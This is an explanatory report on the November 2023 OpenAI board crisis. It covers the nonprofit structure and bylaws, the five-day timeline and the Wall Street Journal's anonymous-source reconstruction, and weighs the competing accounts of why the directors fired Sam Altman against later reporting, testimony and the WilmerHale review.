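# The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

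## OpenAI's board, the five days and the article

"Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI" is a November 2023 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin. It reconstructs how the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and how he fought to return. He had his job back within five days. The directors gave almost no public explanation, so the public learned their reasons largely from reporters, who relied heavily on anonymous sources.

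### How a charity came to control the company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, without any need to earn a return. Funders had committed $1 billion, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. But OpenAI (2019) later announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise that much while keeping its mission first.

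OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company beneath the charity. Investors and employees could earn a return, but only up to a limit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the limit belonged to the charity, whose board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Investors accepted similar terms as late as April 2023. Aestas' *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), the contract for one of the investment companies in the structure, opened with a notice that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to.

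Microsoft still contributed $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023). *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a piece on a Columbia law blog, explains that by the autumn of 2023 there were several layers of companies under the charity, and Microsoft owned a minority of the lowest one. Press reports valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. That November, a sale of employees' shares led by the venture firm Thrive Capital was in preparation, at a price that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

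Mathews (2023) reported in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* that the venture investors had no board seats and that the investment documents contained nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a particular executive leaves. One investor told her that the shareholders had heard nothing of the firing in advance. Microsoft had no seat either, but it had leverage because OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centers. The board had almost complete legal authority over the company, but the company could not operate without Microsoft's computers or its own staff, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had to accept the board's decision.

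### Six directors, four votes

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo, an early Facebook employee who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in 2018. McCauley also held a post at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined in September 2021.

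Toner had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has close ties to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and part of it works on catastrophic risks from AI. The Journal's reporters included EA in their account of the crisis.

Three directors left the board within about six months in 2023, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from archived web pages and tax filings the day after the firing. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments, although the press reported it only in March. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned on 23 March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July to run for president. Nobody replaced them.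 A reader's comment under Loeber's essay attributes the empty seats to a stalemate over new directors, citing the Journal's article and a New York Times report.

The departures cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered a majority from five votes to four, and Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made four. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed, which is plausible but depends on how that person would have voted. He also questioned the independence of the outside directors, because D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley both advised the same AI governance organization. These are fair questions about the board's make-up, but they are not evidence of why it acted, and Loeber himself wrote that the motives were not yet clear.

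The charity's bylaws allowed four directors to act without warning. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the version adopted in January 2016. Under that version, the directors were also the charity's only "members", the people entitled to elect and remove directors. A majority of the members could remove a director in writing, without needing cause, a meeting or notice. The board could dismiss any officer with or without cause, subject to any contract the officer had. But for ordinary board business, a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's consent.

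Together, these rules allowed four of the six directors to act quickly without telling anyone else beforehand. They could sign a document removing Altman and Brockman as directors. As the entire remaining board, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. The directors did not describe the paperwork when they announced the firing, so this is an interpretation of what the rules permitted, and they may have acted differently.

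The 2016 text was also probably not the whole of the rules in 2023. It capped the board at seven, yet OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. Later evidence does support the 2016 text on the main point. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a report by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks on documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, gives a simple majority of the nonprofit board as the old threshold for firing the chief executive. Since October 2025, according to the same report, it has taken two-thirds of the for-profit company's directors who are not employees. That change came with a reorganization, which OpenAI explains in *Built to benefit everyone*. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

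### From 17 to 22 November

On the afternoon of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors held a secret fifteen-minute video call, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The board also reportedly approached Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about taking over. That evening Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a meeting the next day.

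On Friday 17 November, Altman joined the call at noon Pacific time from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Formula One race. The whole board except Brockman was there and told him he was fired. This is Brockman's account, which he posted that weekend and Tech Brew (2023) retold. OpenAI (2023) publicly named Murati interim chief executive and said that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement gave no other reason and no example. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everyone else. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee under the new chief executive, and he quit that evening.

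On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff with an internal memo. He wrote that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". This narrowed the possible explanations without supplying one, and Lightcap was not on the board. Investors had begun to press for Altman's return. According to press reports that weekend, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, then missed the deadline for doing so.

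On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was working to reinstate him, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the leadership changes. The talks collapsed late that evening. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. Sources disagree on whether to date these announcements to Sunday or Monday, because they came around midnight.

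On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees threatened in an open letter to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman on Friday and now wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to all 770 (Associated Press in Newsday, 2023) and held an exclusive license to much of OpenAI's technology. The signatures are good evidence that employees wanted the crisis to end with Altman in charge. They are weaker evidence about whether his critics were right, since few of the signatories could have known what the directors knew, and many had money at stake in the share sale that the firing had derailed.

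Negotiations resumed on Tuesday 21 November, and just after 10pm OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. It was already early morning on 22 November in New York, so some accounts give that as the date of his reinstatement.

The new board took over on 29 November, and Toner (2023) announced her resignation the same day. Altman and Taylor set out the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Murati went back to her old job, Brockman returned as president, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at this stage.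 The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened and later chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

The outcome favored Altman less than the staff letter had demanded. He got his position back and three of his opponents left the board, but he had no vote on it, and an inquiry into the events was still to come.

### The Journal's article

Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin's article appeared on or about 22 November, within hours of the agreement, but the date alone does not show which came first. Seetharaman's post announcing the article mentioned the negotiations since the firing, which suggests that the three did much of their reporting before the outcome was settled. The article is therefore best used as a source on the firing and the campaign to bring Altman back. OpenAI's announcements and other reporters' articles are the sources for the terms of his return.

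The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources. Passages that other writers have quoted from the article attribute its account to "people familiar with the matter", a standard newspaper phrase that covers anyone from a director to an investor's lawyer. Unlike the reporters, readers don't know who these people are and can't weigh their motives. They also can't tell how many of them witnessed a given conversation and how many heard about it afterwards.

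Press accounts of the crisis are harder to corroborate than usual. Only six people sat on OpenAI's board, and perhaps a dozen more executives, advisers and investors took a direct part in the talks. Nearly all of them had a stake in how the story was told, because the dispute over who should run the company was still going on, or had only just ended, when they spoke to reporters. With so few possible sources, two newspapers that printed the same detail that week may have got it from the same person. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and much weaker than a named witness or a document from before the firing.

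## What the article reported from unnamed insiders

Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin published their article while the two sides were still bargaining. Business Insider's *Sam Altman was at the F1 race in Las Vegas* (2023), a short summary of the article, dates it to Tuesday 21 November. The summary is time-stamped 11:27am on the 22nd in India, which was 9:57pm on Tuesday in San Francisco, a few minutes before OpenAI announced the agreement to bring Altman back. It still describes Altman as working for Microsoft and the directors as in talks with him. The Journal may have updated its article later, but the sources for the original version spoke before they knew who would win.

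### The call, and the demand for examples

The Journal reported that Altman was in his Las Vegas hotel room, on a Google Meet video call, when the board fired him. Some of this was already public through Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), which had summarized Brockman's own post three days earlier. Brockman had first-hand knowledge only of a second call, when the directors told him he was being removed from the board, and he presumably heard about the first from Altman. The New York Times account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser adds that Altman had expected only Sutskever to be on his call. The accounts are consistent, and nobody had much reason to make up the detail about the hotel room.

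The Journal's article reported that Altman then lost access to his computer, and that OpenAI's executives demanded examples of his lack of candor from the directors and got none. It also reported questions from federal prosecutors at the U.S. attorney's office in Manhattan. Such questions fall well short of an investigation or a charge, but they would have given the executives a practical reason to want specifics, apart from any loyalty to Altman, because it's hard to answer a prosecutor's questions about an unexplained accusation.

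The executives' complaint is credible, since the board's public announcement contained no examples either. Even in December, Toner declined to give details when the Journal interviewed her for Bobrowsky's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (2023). The directors may still have had examples that they chose to keep private, and the executives could not have known from outside the boardroom whether they did.

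### Toner's paper and the effective altruism label

The article also described a quarrel from the month before the firing. In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Its central idea is the "costly signal", which CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, defines as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer if they back down or fail to deliver. A company that publicly commits to testing its models sends such a signal, because breaking the promise would hurt its reputation. The first two of the paper's three case studies cover military AI and governments' democratic commitments, and only the last covers companies that release language models.

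That case study contained the passages Altman objected to. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers had responded well to GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's risks. But they argued that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. In their account, ChatGPT alarmed OpenAI's competitors into hurrying, and Google created a "green lane" to get its products through internal review faster. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. The Journal quoted the sentence crediting Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to encourage.

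Altman confronted Toner and told her she had harmed the company, according to the reporters' unnamed sources. She told the board that she wished she had phrased some things better. She said she had been writing for academics and hadn't expected a wider audience. Some executives told her that everything about OpenAI ends up in the press. The New York Times quoted an email in which Altman gave his reasons. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology, and he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

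His complaint had some basis, since a sitting director was a named author of a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with a competitor. But the paper mentioned data only briefly, in connection with copyright, so it was only weakly related to the regulator's inquiry. Toner's role also differed from that of an ordinary company director, because her board existed to hold the business to a charitable mission. Considering whether OpenAI had set off a careless race was well within that job. Altman later tried to have her removed, and other reporters soon described that effort in more detail.

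The Journal connected the quarrel to a wider anxiety about EA. Earlier that month a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's best-known supporter, of fraud. OpenAI's leaders and employees worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it. Some of these fears centered on Toner because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. Two days before the firing, they discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean distancing OpenAI further from the EA movement.

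This was a worry about reputation. As the reporters described the Slack discussion, nobody in it was arguing about whether a particular model was safe to release. But the Journal encouraged a bigger interpretation by promising a "battle royale over the future of artificial intelligence" in the article's subheading. The subheading of another Journal article on the crisis, which Seetharaman co-wrote, went further and presented the firing as a sign of EA's influence and of EA's view that AI development must slow down. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an essay that Robison quoted in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

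Toner rejected this explanation. When she left the board, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and she told Bobrowsky that the reason was a lack of trust, not safety. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lightcap, who was trying to hold the company together after the board's decision, had also ruled out safety practices in his memo to staff. The denial deserves some weight because it came from both sides of the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries a lot about AI risk, argued as thezvi in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's allies had done much to spread a false story about safety and EA. His claim is about who talked to whom, and it needs as much caution as the story he disputes. The article better supports the narrower conclusion that EA's bad name made some colleagues see Toner as a liability.

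The reporters' last point about governance was that the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had shifted the board's balance to people "less loyal to Altman and his vision", whom they called academics and outsiders. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* similarly says that the board's mix of public-benefit and corporate interests had arguably shifted away from the corporate side. The departures are a matter of record. "Academics" is a loose description, since Toner was the only one of the three outside directors who worked at a university, and D'Angelo ran a technology company. "Less loyal" is an interpretation, but a good one, since Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

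### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner's critics focused on one remark. The Journal reported that over the weekend after the firing, Altman's old executive team pushed the directors to reinstate him and warned that the firing might bring down the company. Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." In this account, Toner seems to be fine with the company's collapse.

Many early readers took it that way. One commenter in an online discussion that week concluded that Toner simply wanted OpenAI to die for humanity's sake. Another objected that OpenAI's collapse would only make room for competitors who cared less about safety. Some defended her, including one who pointed out that Altman's supporters were the ones threatening to bring the company down if they didn't get their way.

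Others cited OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, under which its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had therefore long accepted in writing that its mission might require it to give way. That supports Toner's general principle, but it doesn't show that November 2023 was such a moment, and nobody was suggesting that a competitor was about to reach AGI.

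In the December interview, Toner gave Bobrowsky her own explanation. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had warned the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations directors owe to the organization they serve, if the firing caused the company to fall apart. She said he argued that they would be breaking the law unless they resigned at once, which she took as an "intimidation tactic". She explained that she had meant her reply to convey that OpenAI's continued existence is not, by definition, necessary for the nonprofit's broader mission. She added that in this case the directors had all worked hard to keep the company succeeding.

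On Toner's account, she was responding to the lawyer's warning and disputing its premise about whom the board served. Destroying a company looks like a breach of duty if the directors owe that duty to the company. But if they owe it to a charity's mission, the company's collapse is a breach only if it damages that mission, which is a matter of judgment. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports her point more narrowly, as a claim that the for-profit arm was not essential. That fits OpenAI's legal structure, since the charity could in principle have continued without the company beneath it.

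Her explanation leaves some questions open, because she gave it after weeks of hostile coverage and the lawyer, whom Bobrowsky did not name, gave no version of his own in the interview. The quoted words also go further than her explanation, since calling a collapse "actually" consistent with the mission claims more than denying that the company is indispensable. The New York Times reported a softer version, in which she said that the company's destruction "could be" consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, later confirmed the substance of the remark under oath and recalled her putting it even more directly.

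Still, her explanation is plausible, and nothing in the remark shows that she wanted OpenAI to fail. Some of her defenders also read too much into it, taking her to mean that no OpenAI would be better than one under Altman's sole control. She may have believed that, but she gave the Journal a different explanation.

### A date inferred from a Slack channel

Many people were asking why Sutskever, an ally of Altman's, had turned on him. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who followed the crisis closely on an online forum, theorized from the Slack detail that Sutskever did so on Wednesday 15 November because of what he read in that channel.

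Branwen's argument was roughly that Altman had been telling directors Toner should go because her paper had damaged the company, but on 15 November executives wrote, where Sutskever could see it, that the real problem was OpenAI's association with EA. On this account, Sutskever now had written proof that Altman had been hiding his motives from the board. The timing seemed to fit, since the board approached Murati the next day and fired Altman the day after. Branwen thought this was about as fast as the board could have moved if it had to schedule a meeting 48 hours ahead. He also cited a report that Toner had still been arranging routine meetings a few days earlier, as if she had no idea what was coming.

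Branwen then used the date to dismiss a popular rumor that a research advance called Q* had frightened the board. He reasoned that Q* could no longer explain the crisis unless something related to it had also happened on 15 November.

The article does not support Branwen's ingenious argument. It reported that the channel "included Sutskever", but not that he read the messages that day, was surprised by them, or replied. The executive it quoted wanted more "independence" for the company, and Branwen interpreted this as evidence of a concealed plan against Toner. The 48-hour rule doesn't help his argument much either, because notice of a meeting would have gone to Altman and Brockman too, and the 2016 bylaws gave a majority a way to act without notice. Someone planning to fire a chief executive by surprise would still have kept her own routine meetings.

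Sutskever's testimony counts heavily against the theory. He said that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his testimony similarly. He was recalling his own state of mind years later, so the length of time may be off. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser account, from December 2023, also said that he and the three outside directors had been talking behind Altman's back "for months". A sudden conversion two days before the firing is very hard to reconcile with either account.

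The Slack discussion could still have affected when Sutskever acted, even if he had been considering the step for a year. Branwen had allowed that Sutskever might have been privately unhappy for some time. Branwen later moved toward this weaker version of the theory by calling the episode "probably the final proximate cause", though no one has shown that it was. A reader of the article in November 2023 could reasonably have wondered whether the Slack messages mattered to Sutskever, but could not have used them to work out when he made his decision.

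### What the sources stood to gain

Talks were still under way, so anyone who spoke to the Journal could hope to affect the outcome. It helped Altman's side if the directors seemed unable to justify their decision and careless of the company's survival, and it helped the directors if Altman appeared to punish criticism. The article contains material that suited each side, so its reporters may well have had sources in both camps, though one well-placed person could also have passed on what the other side was saying.

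Unnamed sources like these are most reliable about things that leave evidence, such as a video call, a published paper, a Slack message or a list of directors, because a source who misreports them risks exposure. They are much less reliable about people's motives, which leave less evidence and were what the two sides were fighting over.

Unnamed insiders also choose what to pass on, so even an honest one can mislead by leaving something out. The Journal's quotation of Toner was accurate enough that she explained it rather than denying it when the paper interviewed her about two weeks later. But the lawyer's warning, which gives the remark a different meaning, became widely known only then. In November, executives who wanted Altman back had little reason to volunteer it, and the directors who could have supplied it were saying almost nothing in public.

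## What other reporters found in the following weeks

Lightcap's memo had attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), many observers assumed there had to be a bigger reason, and over the next three weeks reporters at several outlets looked for one. The earliest accounts dealt mainly with the company's culture and research. By December, more people close to the directors were talking to reporters, and the stories were mostly about Altman's conduct.

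### Rival "tribes" and Q*

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published an early, long account in the Atlantic on 19 November, two days before the Journal's article. They had interviewed ten current and former employees. Hao explained their argument in an interview, *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). Hao said some people had joined OpenAI to build products, and others because they believed its nonprofit could stop the company from commercializing its work if necessary. Altman had called such camps "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff.

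ChatGPT's success drove the camps further apart, because each took it as proof that they had been right. Altman and Brockman sided with the product builders, who saw how much money the technology could make. Sutskever increasingly shared the fears of the other camp, which saw 100 million people using ChatGPT in ways OpenAI had not expected, including abusive ones, and concluded that the company should slow down.

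In a short blog post, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison (2023) thought the article strongly supported the theory that this disagreement had caused the firing. Hao was more careful, telling Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea" why the board had acted, and that she couldn't tell who was driving the leaks or whether Sutskever had started the effort. Her employee sources could describe divisions within the company, but they had not heard the directors' discussions. Their testimony is probably independent of the Journal's, and it shows that people at OpenAI were already arguing about its purpose, but not that this argument decided the vote.

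Reuters reported a more dramatic explanation on 22 November. Two unnamed sources said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), a project whose model could solve math problems at the level of schoolchildren. Some researchers thought this pointed to real reasoning, because a math problem has a single right answer, while language models work by predicting likely next words. The reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Their sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, according to TechCentral's version of the story.

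The story's apparent confirmation from inside OpenAI was weak. In an earlier version, carried by The Jerusalem Post, one source said Murati had told employees about Q* and the letter. OpenAI replied that she had only told them what the media were about to report and had not commented on its accuracy. If so, the source may have mistaken a warning about the story for evidence that it was true.

The Verge's source soon said the board never received a letter warning of an AI breakthrough, though Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was only one person. Two people familiar with the board's thinking then told The Messenger the same thing, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and said it wasn't clear that anyone had written one. The Verge's source may have been one of these two. But an OpenAI spokesperson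 also told Hao that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's decision, so the company and people close to the directors agreed on this point, though they agreed on little else. Q* was a real project, and a letter may have existed without reaching the board, but there is very little support for the claim that either led to the firing.

### The effort to remove Toner

The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board in the weeks before the firing. Its reporters had obtained the email in which he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her over her paper, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Information also reported that he had sought other directors' help against her, as The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) noted.

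The Times presented the quarrel as part of a longer conflict. Willison noted its report that board members had been fighting for over a year, including about who should fill the board's empty seats. He also quoted a passage about a failed attempt to push Altman out in 2021, when a senior scientist who was leaving to form Anthropic went to the board with other researchers.

In the December accounts, Altman phoned Toner after her paper came out. He told her it "could cause problems", according to the New York Times account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. She said it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. He accepted, but then told executives by email that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

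Altman also spoke to other directors individually. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that he suggested to some of them that the rest agreed Toner should resign. One of its sources said Altman told directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." According to the Times account, when directors asked McCauley, she called the claim that she wanted Toner removed "absolutely false".

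Such a claim would have mattered because, under the 2016 bylaws, removing a director took four of the board's six votes. Altman presumably had his own vote and Brockman's, so he needed two more. A director who believed McCauley already wanted Toner out would have thought his own vote could decide the outcome. If Altman only wanted Toner to resign, the appearance of a majority might have been enough.

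The accounts differ on how many people heard the claim. Bajekal and Perrigo (2023) wrote in *CEO of the Year 2023*, Time's profile of Altman, that he told one director something untrue about another's view, while Bloomberg and the Times reported that he spoke to more than one. None of them named the listeners. The listeners are very unlikely to have included Toner or McCauley, so the only first-hand witnesses besides Altman would be Sutskever, D'Angelo and Brockman.

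Altman's side admitted part of this. In the New Yorker, Charles Duhigg quoted a person familiar with Altman's perspective, who said Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to force a director out, but that he had not tried to manipulate the board. An OpenAI spokesperson told both Bloomberg and the Times that the directors' version "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". The two sides agreed that Altman had tried to remove Toner, but disagreed about what he had told the other directors and whether he had meant to mislead them. An honest misunderstanding is possible if, for example, McCauley criticized the paper and Altman took that as agreement, though the words Bloomberg's source attributed to her make that unlikely.

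Bloomberg also reported that, during the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors hesitated because an apology for one incident might make that incident look like the only reason they had fired him. This report too came from unnamed sources, and people make concessions in negotiations that they would not make elsewhere. But if it is accurate, the offer is hard to reconcile with a complete denial.

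The directors' camp consistently described the incident as part of a larger pattern. Duhigg's source said Altman would "play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought", and had done so for years. Bajekal and Perrigo's sources said the episode was one of several that convinced the four directors they could not supervise someone they could not trust, but that it did not spur the firing. The directors who voted with Sutskever also told him they had worried he was a spy sent to test their loyalty, according to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, an article on Hagey's 2025 book about Altman.

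Much of this apparent corroboration may come from the same few people. Duhigg was finishing a long article on Microsoft and OpenAI when the firing happened, as NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage* noted, so he probably had good access to executives at both companies. But for the allegation about Toner, he relied on a source familiar with the events, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Time interviewed more than 20 people and the Times more than 25, but only a few of them could have known what Altman told a particular director. Bloomberg credited the New Yorker and the Times with reporting some of the details first.

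Altman's email and his side's admission that he had been "ham-fisted" are better evidence, because neither depends on the directors' word. They show that he objected to the paper and tried to get Toner off the board. In 2023, the allegation that he misreported McCauley's view depended almost entirely on people close to the directors who had fired him.

### Complaints from senior leaders

On 8 December the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that fall. They said he was psychologically abusive, pitted employees against each other, and caused chaos and delays. Some employees told the directors they feared retaliation. One said Altman had become hostile after hearing critical feedback and had undermined the employee on their own team.

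According to the Post's sources, these complaints led the directors to review Altman's conduct and were a major factor in the decision to fire him. The directors had already been debating whether they could hold him accountable. They weighed the loyalty he inspired in much of the company against the risk of losing key leaders who found him very hard to work with. These details partly explain the "deliberative review process" the board cited in its announcement.

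It also helps explain why the directors misjudged the staff's reaction. Time had reported two days earlier that they expected a different response from the executive team because senior leaders had come to them with concerns. OpenAI responded in a statement to Bloomberg that, after the firing, its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return. The statement is fair about the leaders' final position, but it doesn't show that nobody had complained. An executive who feared retaliation would have had an extra reason to support Altman publicly once he looked likely to win.

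The finding had the same weakness as the reports about Toner. The Post relied on two people with knowledge of the situation, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*, and the complainants did not come forward. Time also cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, possibly the same two. Readers in 2023 could reasonably believe the directors had heard complaints, but had much less evidence about whether the complaints were justified.

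The Times reported other grievances. Three people said the board worried that Altman was not sharing all his plans for an AI chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East. In October, Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and two people said Sutskever told directors he might quit. Sutskever's lawyer called that claim "categorically false".

The same account qualifies the Journal's report that the directors could not give executives an example of Altman's lack of candor. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said publicly. They told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons, and this refusal badly hurt their effort to win over the staff.

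### Safety or trust

Robert McMillan and Seetharaman wrote the companion Journal piece that linked the firing to EA. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and other evidence also supports the link. The Times reported that all three outside directors worried about AI becoming more intelligent than humans, and that some board members thought ChatGPT's success conflicted with making AI safe. Sutskever had come to fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Shear, whom the board later chose as interim chief executive, had publicly argued for developing AI slowly.

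But the directors' first choice was Murati, who ran OpenAI's technology and would have been an odd pick if they wanted to halt its work. Shear also denied the theory in a post that Max Read reproduced in his newsletter. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without its support for commercializing OpenAI's models. According to Time, the board also said there had been no dispute over product safety, commercialization or the pace of research. The directors had reason to say this even if it wasn't true, because they needed to calm employees and investors. Still, no reporter in those weeks identified a product launch or research project that the board had fired Altman to stop.

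The case that distrust was the motive is stronger because it involves specific conduct, above all the conversations about Toner. Mowshowitz, in *New Things Have Come To Light*, also concluded that the fight was mostly not about AI safety. In the statement Robison quoted, Toner denied wanting to slow OpenAI down and said the directors' decision was about their ability to supervise the company.

That statement also suggests how safety could have mattered without being the subject of the dispute. The outside directors depended on Altman and his staff for information. If he misled them, they could not judge whether a model was safe to release, even if they had no objection to the models OpenAI was building at the time. On this view, dishonesty that another company's board might tolerate was unacceptable at OpenAI, because the board's job was to ensure a potentially dangerous technology benefited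 humanity.

Later reporting made this view more persuasive. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board OpenAI and Microsoft used to review new models had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes a 2025 Atlantic article by Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former employees. She reported that Altman had seemed to be trying to get around safety processes, and that Sutskever told three directors he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button" for AGI.

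This view can be too broad, since almost any dishonesty by OpenAI's chief executive could count as a safety problem. It is most convincing where Altman allegedly misinformed the board about safety itself, as in the GPT-4 example. The incident that dominated the 2023 coverage was about who should sit on the board, and it relates to safety only because board members were supposed to oversee Altman.

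## What named witnesses, documents and sworn testimony showed

In 2023, most of the evidence about Altman's conduct came from anonymous sources. Over the next two and a half years, several people involved spoke publicly, some under oath, and lawyers and reporters obtained a memo that Sutskever had written for the outside directors before the firing.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to examine the firing. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. When they finished in March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary a few paragraphs long. The company said the lawyers had briefed the committee several times, but did not say whether they had written a fuller report.

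According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about OpenAI's finances, the safety or security of its products, the pace of development, or the company's statements to investors and customers. The lawyers found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

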